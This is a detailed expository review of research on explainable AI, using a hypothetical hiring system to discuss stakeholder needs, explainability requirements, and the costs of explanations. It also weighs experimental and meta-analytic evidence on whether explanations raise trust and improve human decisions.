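The model helps researchers decide what to measure, but it is less useful as a theory because it doesn't predict which explanation will work for whom. "Context" covers time, stakes, workplace, social circumstances and more, so researchers can attribute any experimental result to context afterwards. Langer and colleagues present the model as a guide for research. They reviewed more than a hundred publications and found that most only assert that explainability can satisfy a particular want.

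### Having a property and being able to tell

A stakeholder who cares about fairness may want the system to be fair and also want to be able to tell whether it is. Langer and colleagues call these the substantial and the epistemic side of satisfaction. Explanations can help people assess any property they care about, but only sometimes help to produce it. A recruiter who wants to keep control of her decisions gains some control by understanding the system's scores, but an explanation doesn't by itself make a system fairer. The distinction resembles the two conditions in Kästner and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness, and Kästner co-wrote both papers.

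*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) illustrates the difference with a mathematical model of hiring. In each round, a recruiter chooses the job and gender she prefers, and an applicant simultaneously chooses the job and gender to apply with. He gets an offer if they match. In the explainable version he then sees what she preferred, while in the other he learns only that he should have done something differently. Although the explanation tells him more, he has no strategy in either version that guarantees he will eventually get an offer. The recruiter can also keep selecting by gender in the explainable version, but applicants find out.

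### Who the stakeholders are

Langer and colleagues distinguish five classes of stakeholders and discuss two things that each typically wants. Users, such as the recruiter, want a usable system and the right amount of trust in it. Developers want to verify that it works as intended and to improve its performance. Affected parties, such as applicants, want it to be fair and ethical. Deployers, the people who decide to introduce the system (here the insurance company's managers), want it to be legal and want employees to accept it. Regulators want systems to be trustworthy and want to know whom to hold accountable for mistakes.

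One person can belong to several classes, and the list may be incomplete. HIIG's *XAI Clinic Abstract* (2022) argues for giving public and community advocates a bigger role. They care less about one applicant's result than about the model as a whole and its limitations.

*Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (Patel, 2026) casts some doubt on how much a person's role reveals about the explanation they need. Patel interviewed 26 people, including engineers, AI developers, drivers, police officers and lawyers, about a series of crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. All but two asked why the car had failed to perceive the obstacle, and 23 asked about more than one kind of action, such as braking or warning the driver. Patel found no pattern linking people's roles to the actions they asked about. Only the phrasing differed by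 role. Engineers and developers tended to ask about root causes in neutral terms, while police officers, judges and lawyers tended to ask who was to blame.

The study included only one policymaker and one pedestrian among its 26 people, so it could easily have missed such patterns. People who ask the same question may also need different answers. A developer who asks "Why didn't it see the fire engine?" might need to know about a fault in the image data, while a lawyer might need the name of whoever approved the software. Still, the result is a reason to ask the recruiters themselves what they want to know instead of inferring it from their job title.

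### Five requirements for the hiring system

With the blanks filled in, the contract could contain requirements like the following. The thresholds are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

| For whom | About what | When | In what form | For what goal | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | What in this CV raised or lowered the score, compared with the average applicant | Beside the score, before she decides | Bar chart that she can read in ten seconds | Deciding whether to overrule the score | Among 20 scores, she finds three of four planted errors and queries at most two sound scores |
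| Rejected applicant | The smallest realistic change that would have earned an invitation | With the rejection | Two sentences in plain language | Deciding whether to apply again | Nine in ten applicants can name the change, and the model confirms it when rerun |
| Developer | How the model uses each feature across all applicants | Before every release | Tables and raw data | Finding faults | She finds a fault that a colleague has planted within a day |
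| Company's head of personnel | Which posts the system suits and where it is unreliable | Before purchase | Two-page summary | Deciding where to use it | She sorts ten vacancies into suitable and unsuitable with at most one mistake |
| Regulator | How errors and invitations differ between groups, and which features cause this | Every year and after each update | Report with the underlying records | Deciding whether the system discriminates | An outside inspector obtains the same figures from the records |

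The recruiter's chart could mislead the applicant, even though it is faithful to the model. It shows minus twelve for experience because it compares him with the average applicant, who has two more years. This correctly explains to the recruiter why the applicant scored below the others. But the applicant needs to know how much more experience would have been enough. If the company sent him the same chart, he might conclude that he needed two more years, when one would have been enough.

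The tests in the table can also miss a lack of understanding. Bohlender and Köhl warn against measuring understanding only by its effects, because an engineer who receives a ready-made repair can fix a bug without understanding it. An applicant can likewise repeat the sentence about a third year without understanding it. The company could also ask him whether a third year would guarantee an invitation next time. It would not, because the vendor may have changed the model by then.

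### What explanations can cost

An explanation that helps one stakeholder may harm another, or conflict with something else the same person wants. Langer and colleagues mention that if a company explains low scores on a selection test, people may game the test by learning how to get high scores without being more suitable. How serious this is depends on the feature. An applicant who responds by working for another year gains real experience, but one who learns that English at level 5 would have brought him to 62 may just claim level 5 on his next application. The company could keep the explanation and introduce a language test.

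Privacy becomes a problem when the explanation uses other people's data. If the applicant is shown three earlier candidates with similar CVs and scores, he might recognize them, especially in a small town. Composite CVs would protect them, but he could not then check his treatment against real cases. The regulator's report raises a different privacy issue, because the company must know which applicants are disabled to compare, for example, error rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants.

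Explanations can also reveal trade secrets. Suppose three applicants scored by the two-feature system compare their results. The first has two years' experience and English at level 3, and scores 54. The second has three years' experience and the same level of English, and scores 60. The third has two years' experience and English at level 4, and scores 58. They can work out from the differences that a year is worth six points and a level of English four. Subtracting these points from any of the scores leaves the constant, 30, so they now have the vendor's whole formula. A complex model would take far more cases to copy, but a competitor could collect them. The vendor could show the details only to a regulator who promises confidentiality, which would help with accountability but leave applicants without reasons.

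The charts also take the recruiter time to read. With three hundred CVs, charts that take two minutes each add ten hours of work, while charts that take ten seconds each add fifty minutes. The company could show charts only for borderline scores, but then recruiters would never see a bad reason behind a very low score. Langer and colleagues add that novices who want to learn a system may welcome details that would make an expert reject it.

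Some conflicts arise because stakeholders want different things. In an earlier study by Langer, giving participants more information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent but also less acceptable. A regulator would welcome the transparency, but the company would regret the loss of acceptance. Langer and colleagues want ethicists and lawyers to help decide which wants are justified, because some are not. For example, a driver may want an autonomous car to put the driver's survival above everyone else's. The company's wish for acceptance is legitimate, but hardly so if the company can gain acceptance only by concealing a fault.

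### How analysts find out what people need

Asking people whether they want an explanation doesn't work well, because they see no downside to saying yes. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) instead asked 84 people to name the three programs they had used most recently and to describe what had confused or frustrated them. The researchers identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers.

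| Kind of need | Share of all needs |
|---|---|
| How to operate or navigate the program | 50.5% |
| Why the program behaves as it does | 30.2% |
| Terms and elements specific to the program or its field | 8.6% |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% |
| Design of the user interface | 3.5% |

Needs concerning an algorithm and its outputs, the main subject of XAI, belong to the second row and made up only 4.8 per cent of the total. People often wanted to know things like how to sort emails into folders. But the survey mostly covered programs such as messengers, office software and websites, which seldom make important decisions about their users. A job applicant rejected by a program will probably care more about the algorithm. Going by the survey, the recruiter using that program may first want to know how to sort applicants by date.

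*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compares three ways of collecting explanation needs, using the personnel management software of a large German IT consulting company. The study included two focus groups of six employees each, 18 interviews and an online survey with 188 usable responses. The survey produced the most distinct needs, 327, but this was fewer than two per respondent, compared with 10.7 per person in interviews and 3.2 in focus groups. Interviews also produced the most distinct needs per hour of everyone's time, about 12.7, against 9.2 for the survey and 5.9 for the focus groups.

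All these figures come from participants who had not yet seen a checklist of possible needs. When the interviewers showed it to the same nine people, the average rose from 10.7 to 14.8. Nine others who had the checklist from the start averaged only 11.7, perhaps because it narrowed their thinking. But people rarely thought of privacy and security without it. The three methods together yielded two such needs before the checklist and nine once participants had seen it. Klünder recommends combining interviews with surveys, and asking open questions before introducing a checklist. However, the number of needs doesn't measure their importance, and one analyst did most of the classifying.

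Analysts must also turn these needs into requirements that developers can use. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025) offer a sentence with four blanks: who wants the explanation, about what, from which source and in what context. They tried it on software that recognizes what is happening during an operation. One existing requirement was that the system should log meaningful error messages. In the new version, a surgeon receives an explanation of the error on a screen, in an "intuitive and understandable framework". An analyst needed five and a quarter hours, including the introduction, to work through 14 requirements and draw up example scenarios.

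The new version is clearer about who needs the explanation, but a tester still can't check whether a framework is intuitive. The template has no blank for the goal or the test, so an analyst can complete it without specifying what would count as success. The trial also involved only one project and one analyst.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) try to automate part of this work in *Automatic generation of explainability requirements and software explanations from user reviews*, starting from users' reviews of software. Reviews are easy to collect, but Droste and colleagues point out that people mostly write them about problems that have annoyed them badly. Rejected applicants may never learn which program scored them, so they can't review it. The company wouldn't reach them by interviewing its own staff either. To find out what explanation they need, it would have to contact the applicants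 it has just rejected.

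## Do explanations raise the trust people report?

Most publications that link explanations to trust do not test the link. For their 2021 review, Langer and colleagues collected publications that present explainability as a way to give stakeholders something they want. Of the 78 that concerned trust, 67 did not test the claim. Of the other eleven, two supported it and three had mixed results, for instance because one kind of explanation worked and another didn't. Six were inconclusive, in some cases because the effect was not statistically significant.

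This tally doesn't settle whether explanations raise trust. Langer and colleagues were concerned with appropriate trust, so an explanation that lowered trust in a bad system would count as a success. An inconclusive result also doesn't show that explanations have no effect, since a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

Kästner and colleagues cite more studies against the explainability-trust hypothesis than for it, but some of the evidence against it is indirect. In one study, an explanation did not change how fair healthcare workers found an automated system's scheduling decisions. Studies of AI-based hiring measured things like perceived fairness and had mixed results. Perceived fairness is different from trust, though people who find a decision fair may well trust the system more. Two older experiments that measured trust itself are stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

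### Students with disappointing grades

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested how students react to explanations of their grades. Kizilcec had been in a university class whose professor used an algorithm to correct for strict and lenient markers. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that this drew many complaints. The professor emailed everyone a full explanation of the algorithm and got more complaints, some of them angrier, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library, a website about governance.

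The experiment took place on Coursera, an online learning platform where students mark each other's essays and an algorithm turns those marks into a final grade. Each of the 103 participants received one of three levels of information. Those at the low level got only their grade. Those at the medium level also got a paragraph explaining the grading process. Those at the high level got all of this, plus the marks each peer had given them and the exact adjustments the algorithm had made.

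Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally at all three levels of explanation. At the low level, students whose grade was lower than they had expected trusted it less than the others did. The paragraph removed this difference, but it returned when students also saw the marks and adjustments.

Kizilcec concludes that designers should avoid providing too little or too much transparency. But the high level differed from the medium one in content as well as quantity. Suppose a student's peers gave her 85, 70 and 64, an average of 73, and the algorithm adjusted this to 68. She learns that one peer thought highly of her essay and that the algorithm took five points off. She may trust the system less because of these facts rather than the amount of information. A long explanation without any awkward facts might not have had this effect.

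The groups were also small. If Kizilcec divided the students evenly, each level had about 34, and only some of them were disappointed. Still, the study's participants were the people affected by the decisions, which is unusual. A rejected applicant is in a similar position to a student with a poor grade, while an invited applicant may hardly care how the software works.

### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

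Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to imagine that they managed a company's social media accounts and had to find offensive tweets. Each participant judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again with a machine-learning classifier's verdicts shown beside them. The classifier judged 97, 76 or 3 per cent of tweets correctly, depending on the group. The researchers produced the least accurate classifier by training the most accurate one on reversed labels.

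Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. To check the difference between the two sets, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers produced their original classification in 97 to 100 per cent of cases with the influential words, and in 72 to 77 per cent with the random words.

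Of the 327 people who took part, 286 gave usable answers, or about 32 in each of the nine groups. They rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5 in a 19-item questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Neither kind of highlighting raised trust in any of the classifiers. Both kinds lowered it for the best classifier, and highlighting random words lowered it for the middling one. Accuracy had a larger effect than explanations. Without highlighting, trust in the best classifier was one point higher than in the worst, while the largest difference due to highlighting was 0.4 points.

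A faithful explanation lowered the trust people reported in a classifier that was nearly always right. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest this is because people expect an algorithm to reason as they do. The classifier had learned statistical associations, so the words that influenced it weren't always those a person would have chosen. Participants who saw only its decisions had no reason to notice this. Those who saw the influential words reported less trust, but they were more willing to follow the best classifier when it was wrong than those who saw no explanation.

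Highlighting four words explains very little, because it shows what the classifier used but not why it mattered. Most people can also tell within seconds whether a tweet is offensive, so participants had little need for the system or its reasons. Someone who can't easily judge the answer, like a recruiter with an unfamiliar type of CV, may value an explanation more.

### Recent experiments in which trust rose

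In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a written commentary helps people with the charts that XAI methods produce. Their 128 online participants looked at charts from seven cases, including credit risk, heart attacks and a model that predicted people's jobs from their biographies. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order varied between participants.

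The text raised average trust by 0.255 points on a five-point scale, from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants also felt that they understood the models better, and Truss and colleagues calculated how much of the gain in trust went along with this. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each additional point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points more trust:

0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239.

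This accounts for nearly the whole gain, and the remaining 0.016 points could easily be due to chance. An earlier round with 63 other participants and an older language model gave similar results.

The calculation does not prove that understanding caused the trust. The researchers varied the text and did not directly vary participants' understanding, so participants who liked the text may have given higher ratings on both questions. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. They also measured trust with only one question per case.

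There are two further reasons for caution. Participants without the text still had a chart, so the experiment did not compare having an explanation with having none. The text also did more than interpret the chart, because the researchers had told the language model to end with the practical benefits and to mention improvements in accuracy where it could. For a system that finds faulty circuit boards, the text included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A participant who ignored the chart could have trusted the system more because of that claim alone.

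Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python programs, with advice from an AI. For three changes, participants saw only the AI's recommendation. For another three, they also saw its reasons (a partial explanation), and for another three they saw the reasons, highlighted code and detailed comments on that code (a full explanation). Average reported trust was 3.41 with no explanation, 3.77 with a partial one and 3.99 with a full one. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the full explanation and none was statistically significant. Participants followed the AI most often with the partial explanation, although they reported the most trust with the full one.

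All the AI's recommendations matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so participants never saw bad advice. Gao and colleagues also report that a flaw in how their software shuffled the tasks made some code changes appear more often with one level of explanation than with another. The changes themselves may therefore explain part of the difference in trust. Following advice from an earlier analysis of the scale, they left out the questionnaire's only item about being wary of the AI. If Peters and Visser are right that people can trust and distrust a system at the same time, the study could have missed a rise in distrust.

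In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 participants tried to soft-boil simulated eggs. An AI suggested settings for the cooking machine, some of them slightly wrong, and participants adjusted them. For the first three eggs, they saw only the suggested settings. For the next three, they also saw an explanation of which settings to change, as a bar chart, a list of rules or ordinary sentences. Total trust scores rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on a scale from 19 to 95, or about 0.14 points per question. The format of the explanation made no significant difference.

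Even this small rise is hard to attribute to the explanations themselves. The eggs with explanations always came second, after participants had had some practice. The explanations also contained better advice, and the share of perfect eggs rose from 29 to 54 per cent, so participants may have trusted the system more because it had become more useful. Their scores for general readiness to trust technology also rose, from 2.8 to 3.0. Working with three virtual eggs is unlikely to change that general readiness, so success may have made participants answer all the questions more favourably.

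Two other studies also found that people reported more trust when they were given explanations. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants decided on loan applications with the help of an AI. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with contextual ones and 4.22 with interactive ones, and the effect was largest among novices. In *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), 40 people used an assistant for public transport in virtual reality. Those who got explanations reported more trust, but the study found no such effect on their behaviour.

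Some of these results cast doubt on the idea that explanations raise trust by helping people predict what a system will do. Gao and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how predictable participants considered the AI. In the egg experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues found no gain on the part of the trust questionnaire that covers understanding and predictability. In the tweet experiment, participants rated the best classifier slightly more predictable without an explanation (3.2) than with one (3.0 or 2.9). Explanations may therefore improve people's opinion of a system without making it seem more predictable.

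### Studies of clinicians

Doctors have more reason than most online volunteers to care whether an AI is right. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, searched 778 publications for studies that measured how explanations affect the trust of practising clinicians, and found ten. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect varied with the form of the explanation.

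The five positive studies are weaker evidence than this count suggests. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This correlation leaves open whether explanations caused the trust. In a study of pathologists, 70 per cent agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10 per cent disagreed. But people often misjudge what changed their attitudes, and they tend to agree when asked a question like this. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. The remaining two had 10 and 86 participants.

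The studies that found no effect aren't much stronger. One had two participants, and another had 13 radiologists and used their confidence as a stand-in for trust. Only the third, in which 223 physicians examined X-rays with or without annotations, was large enough for its result to mean much.

The last two studies, both by the same team, help explain why results vary. In one, 24 physicians and pharmacists often skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or irrelevant, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In the other, 41 practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other kinds of explanation, but this did not change how competent they thought the system was.

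Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies. Counting results also gives a study of two physicians the same weight as a study of 223. The review supports the conclusion that clinicians sometimes report more trust when they get clear, relevant explanations.

Clinicians may also want explanations for reasons other than trust. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists search recordings for brief disruptions of sleep with help from an AI, with or without explanations. They overwhelmingly favoured the version with explanations, and seven would have adopted the system with minor changes or none. But a specialist who doesn't fully trust an AI has more reason to want a version she can check, so their preference isn't clear evidence of trust.

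### What a correlation of 0.2 means

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into a single estimate. It found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305 and kept 90.

Correlations run from −1 to 1. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Another way to picture this is to assume that every study compared two equally large groups, one with explanations and one without. A correlation r then corresponds to a difference between the groups of

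2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations, which is about 0.4 when r is 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, as in some of the experiments with programmers, people with explanations would report about a third of a point more trust. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with explanations would report more trust in about 61 per cent of pairs, instead of 50.

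The studies behind this average differ widely. Atf and Lewis report an I-squared of 78 per cent, which means that about 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Their other figures imply that the true correlation varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.095, so most true correlations would lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. An insurance company could not tell from the average whether explanations would raise its own recruiters' trust in the system noticeably or hardly at all.

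The correlation also doesn't show that adding an explanation causes trust, which would require experiments that randomly assign who gets an explanation. Atf and Lewis give one overall figure without separating such experiments from surveys, and surveys may make up much of their material. They excluded papers that lacked certain statistics, including composite reliability, which is typical of questionnaire research. Their narrow confidence interval also suggests around 35,000 participants in total, or nearly 400 per study, which is more than Papenmeier and colleagues recruited for nine conditions.

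In a survey, the same person often rates both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, so a recruiter who likes the software may give it high marks for everything. Trust may also lead people to use explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more, with a correlation of 0.26, but either could have caused the other. Papenmeier and colleagues mention a study of an art recommender in which people who felt they understood the system trusted it more, although making the system more transparent had no direct effect on trust.

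The meta-analysis is also internally inconsistent. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the main text, and on their own scale anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. They write that 30 of the 90 studies used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, although they had excluded qualitative studies that didn't report statistics. A few such studies might have contained usable numbers, but it is hard to see how 30 could have yielded a correlation.

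They also report two versions of their main result, a correlation of 0.196 with a Z-value of 17.1 and a correlation of 0.194 with a Z-value of 7.68. The Z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A Z-value of 7.68 would imply a confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.24, but the one they give is 0.174 to 0.210. The first set of figures is internally consistent. The average is less certain than the narrow interval suggests, though none of this shows that the true value is far from 0.2. Their search also began with 2017, so it could not have included Kizilcec's experiment from the year before.

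An average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations would help explain why many individual experiments are inconclusive. An experiment with 32 people in each of two groups, as in the tweet study, would find a statistically significant effect of that size only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 100 people per group.

### Why explanations sometimes fail

Small samples can explain why a study finds no clear rise in trust, but they less readily explain a significant fall. Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation may not raise trust: people already trust the system as much as they can, the explanation reveals a problem, or people can't understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system. They propose a meta-analysis to find out how often each happens. Atf and Lewis did not sort their studies this way, so the question is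 still open, but individual experiments offer some clues.

Very high initial trust explains few of the disappointing results. In the tweet experiment, participants without an explanation rated their trust in even the best classifier at an average of only 3.0 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly all of them could have trusted it more. High initial trust may have limited the effect in one case in the study by Truss and colleagues. The model that predicted jobs from biographies had the highest average trust of the seven, 4.18, and was the only one for which the text did not raise trust significantly. But the effects did not differ reliably between the seven cases, so this may be chance. High initial trust also can't explain why an explanation would lower trust.

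An explanation can lower trust by revealing a real problem or by suggesting one that doesn't exist. Kizilcec's students may have lost trust because they found out that their peers disagreed or that the algorithm had marked them down. In the tweet experiment, random words offered as explanations made the middling classifier look bad. The fault was in the explanations, but participants had no way to know that.

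This reason may also account for some of the positive results, because participants in those studies had few problems to find. The programmers received only correct recommendations, and the texts about the charts emphasized each system's benefits. The egg experiment is a partial exception, because trust rose even though the explanations showed that some of the suggested settings needed changing. But the explanations also told people what to do about it, and a fault may damage trust less if people can correct it. In Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage experiments, too, people trusted an imperfect aid more when they knew why it might err.

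The evidence that people often fail to understand explanations is stronger. Truss and colleagues found larger gains in trust among people who rarely used XAI tools, and the largest gains for the two charts that participants had understood least. This suggests that many participants had found the charts alone too difficult. In the tweet experiment, highlighting did not make people feel that they understood the best classifier any better, and their trust did not rise either. Even a clear explanation can be useless if people lack the facts to apply it. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), one type of counterfactual explanation made people rely more on an AI, but the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about each case.

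This reason could also explain Kizilcec's result, since students may have been unable to follow the detailed adjustments to their marks. The experiment can't show whether they understood the figures and disliked them or didn't understand them. Nearly all of these studies share this weakness because they relied on people's own reports of whether they understood an explanation and did not test their understanding.

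People's trust may also depend on something the explanation doesn't address, a possibility Kästner and colleagues don't list. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and methods, but they trusted it mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit. Likewise, an applicant who thinks the insurance company wants to save money may read an accurate explanation of his score and trust the system no more.

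### An experiment that could separate the reasons

Suppose researchers ask 800 recruiters to rate ten applicants each, using the scoring system without charts. Half use a sound system and half use one that marks people down for career breaks. The recruiters report their trust, then rate twenty more applicants. For these, half of the users of each system get a bar chart with every score, while the others continue without one so that practice affects both groups equally. Half of the recruiters in every group also get a short lesson on how to read such charts. At the end, all the recruiters report their trust again and try to predict their system's scores for five new CVs.

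The three reasons lead to different predictions. If high initial trust is the obstacle, the charts should raise trust only among recruiters who started with little of it. If the charts reveal problems, trust in the sound system should rise and trust in the faulty one should fall. If recruiters don't understand the charts, the charts should have little effect on those who didn't get the lesson. Because the researchers assign the lesson at random, they could also find out whether understanding causes trust, which Truss and colleagues could not.

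With 400 recruiters on each side, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a general rise in trust of 0.2 standard deviations, and the same chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 for the sound system combined with an equal fall for the faulty one. Applicants would need a separate experiment that included people who expected an invitation and didn't get one, because in Kizilcec's study explanations made a difference only to students whose grades had disappointed them.

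## Do explanations help people follow good advice and reject bad advice?

Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a clerk's job on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, meaning they matched the ratings of six graduate students of work psychology. The other three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score. The charts for the wrong scores were also too negative, and the researchers hoped that participants would compare them with the CV, notice the contradiction and correct the score.

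The charts made little difference to people's ratings when the scores were accurate. When the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation.

Participants' ratings differed from the accurate scores by an average of 15 points and from the wrong scores by an average of 27. Participants made mistakes with both kinds of score, since a perfect judge would have agreed with the accurate ones and ignored the wrong ones.

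### When a score comes as a surprise

Hunsicker and colleagues think people detect errors mainly by noticing results they didn't expect. For example, a recruiter who reads a good CV expects a good score, so a bad score makes her wonder what went wrong. After each applicant, participants rated how unexpected the algorithm's score was on a five-point scale. Accurate scores averaged 2.7 and wrong ones 3.4.

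That difference, 0.62 points before rounding, accounts for the whole loss of trust in the algorithm after wrong scores. It accounts for less than half of what people did with the scores. Each additional point of surprise went with ratings 8.5 points further from the score, so surprise explains

0.62 × 8.5 = 5.3

of the 12.3 points by which the two averages differ. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the number itself also acts as an anchor. People who see a low score give a lower rating, whether or not the score surprises them.

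The charts did not make wrong scores more surprising, although they should have. They did make people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.0 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). They had no noticeable effect on reported trust, so measuring only trust would not have revealed the harm they did.

This finding came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers added after their hypothesis about the charts had failed. The wrong scores were also all too low, and a chart full of negative bars is consistent with a low score. The result might differ for scores that are too high or for charts that contradict the score. Experience does not seem to protect people, though, since the results were much the same for the roughly 40 per cent of participants who had selected applicants before.

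### Confidence figures, explanations and joint accuracy

Designers had reason to expect explanations to expose doubtful advice. If a system is unsure about an applicant, no feature of the CV should count strongly for or against him. A chart of how much each feature counted would then have only short bars, which might warn the recruiter. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared such charts with a plain statement of the system's confidence.

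Participants guessed whether people in the 1994 US census had earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After practising on 20 cases, they judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of adopting a model's prediction. They earned five cents for each correct answer and lost two for each wrong one. In the first experiment, with 72 people, half saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. This group adopted its predictions more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. The others relied on it about equally at every level of confidence, because they could not tell which predictions were likely to be right.

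In the second experiment, nine people saw bar charts instead of confidence figures. The model's confidence did not affect how often they switched to its prediction, and they did not differ significantly from people who saw neither charts nor figures. Experiments with groups of nine can reliably detect only very large effects, so this is weak evidence that charts do not help. The evidence that confidence figures help is much stronger.

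Even the confidence figures did not make people's final answers more accurate. Participants alone were right in 65 per cent of cases and the model in 75 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that the model was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence, and that the cases where its confidence was low were also hard for people. To see why this matters, suppose a hiring system and two recruiters judge the same 100 applicants, and the system reports high confidence for half of them.

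| Correct judgements | System confident (50) | System unsure (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Anna alone | 38 | 27 | 65 |
| Anna, following the system only when it is confident | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| Beate alone | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Beate, following the system only when it is confident | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Anna and Beate are equally accurate on their own and rely on the system in the same sensible way. Both are more accurate with the system than alone, but only Beate is more accurate than the system itself, because she knows something about the applicants it has trouble classifying. Anna would be more accurate if she always followed the system. An experiment can therefore find no improvement in accuracy even when people have become better at judging when to rely on the system.

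Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which explanations made people's decisions more accurate. The explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right in 87 per cent of cases and unaided people in 51 per cent. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will improve their results.

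Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as its users. They tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. On three sets of tasks, people helped by the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

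These results concern explanations that accompany a model's output. A model that is interpretable by design might do better, since its users can see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes randomized experiments on this with 3,800 participants. The models behaved identically and differed only in how many features they used and whether participants could see their inner workings.

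Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Transparency also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. For example, a recruiter who is calculating how a model scores years of experience may overlook that the CV lists a job the applicant can't have held.

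This weakens one argument for interpretable models, that users will catch their errors. It does not affect the argument that developers and auditors can find faults in such models, because these people examine a model at length and search for faults deliberately.

### The average effect

Experiments differ in their tasks, their explanations and the quality of the AI. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, were the first to pool such results, from nine articles. People with AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.59 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had AI advice without explanations was only 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations might help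 a great deal in one setting and do serious harm in another.

Haag repeated the analysis with 27 articles containing 33 studies. The comparison against no help included about 4,600 participants, and the comparison against AI advice alone included about 7,700. All effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| Explained AI advice compared with | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
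| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice rather than the explanation. In an experiment on loan decisions where people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would amount to one more correct decision in a hundred, compared with about six more for an effect of 0.52.

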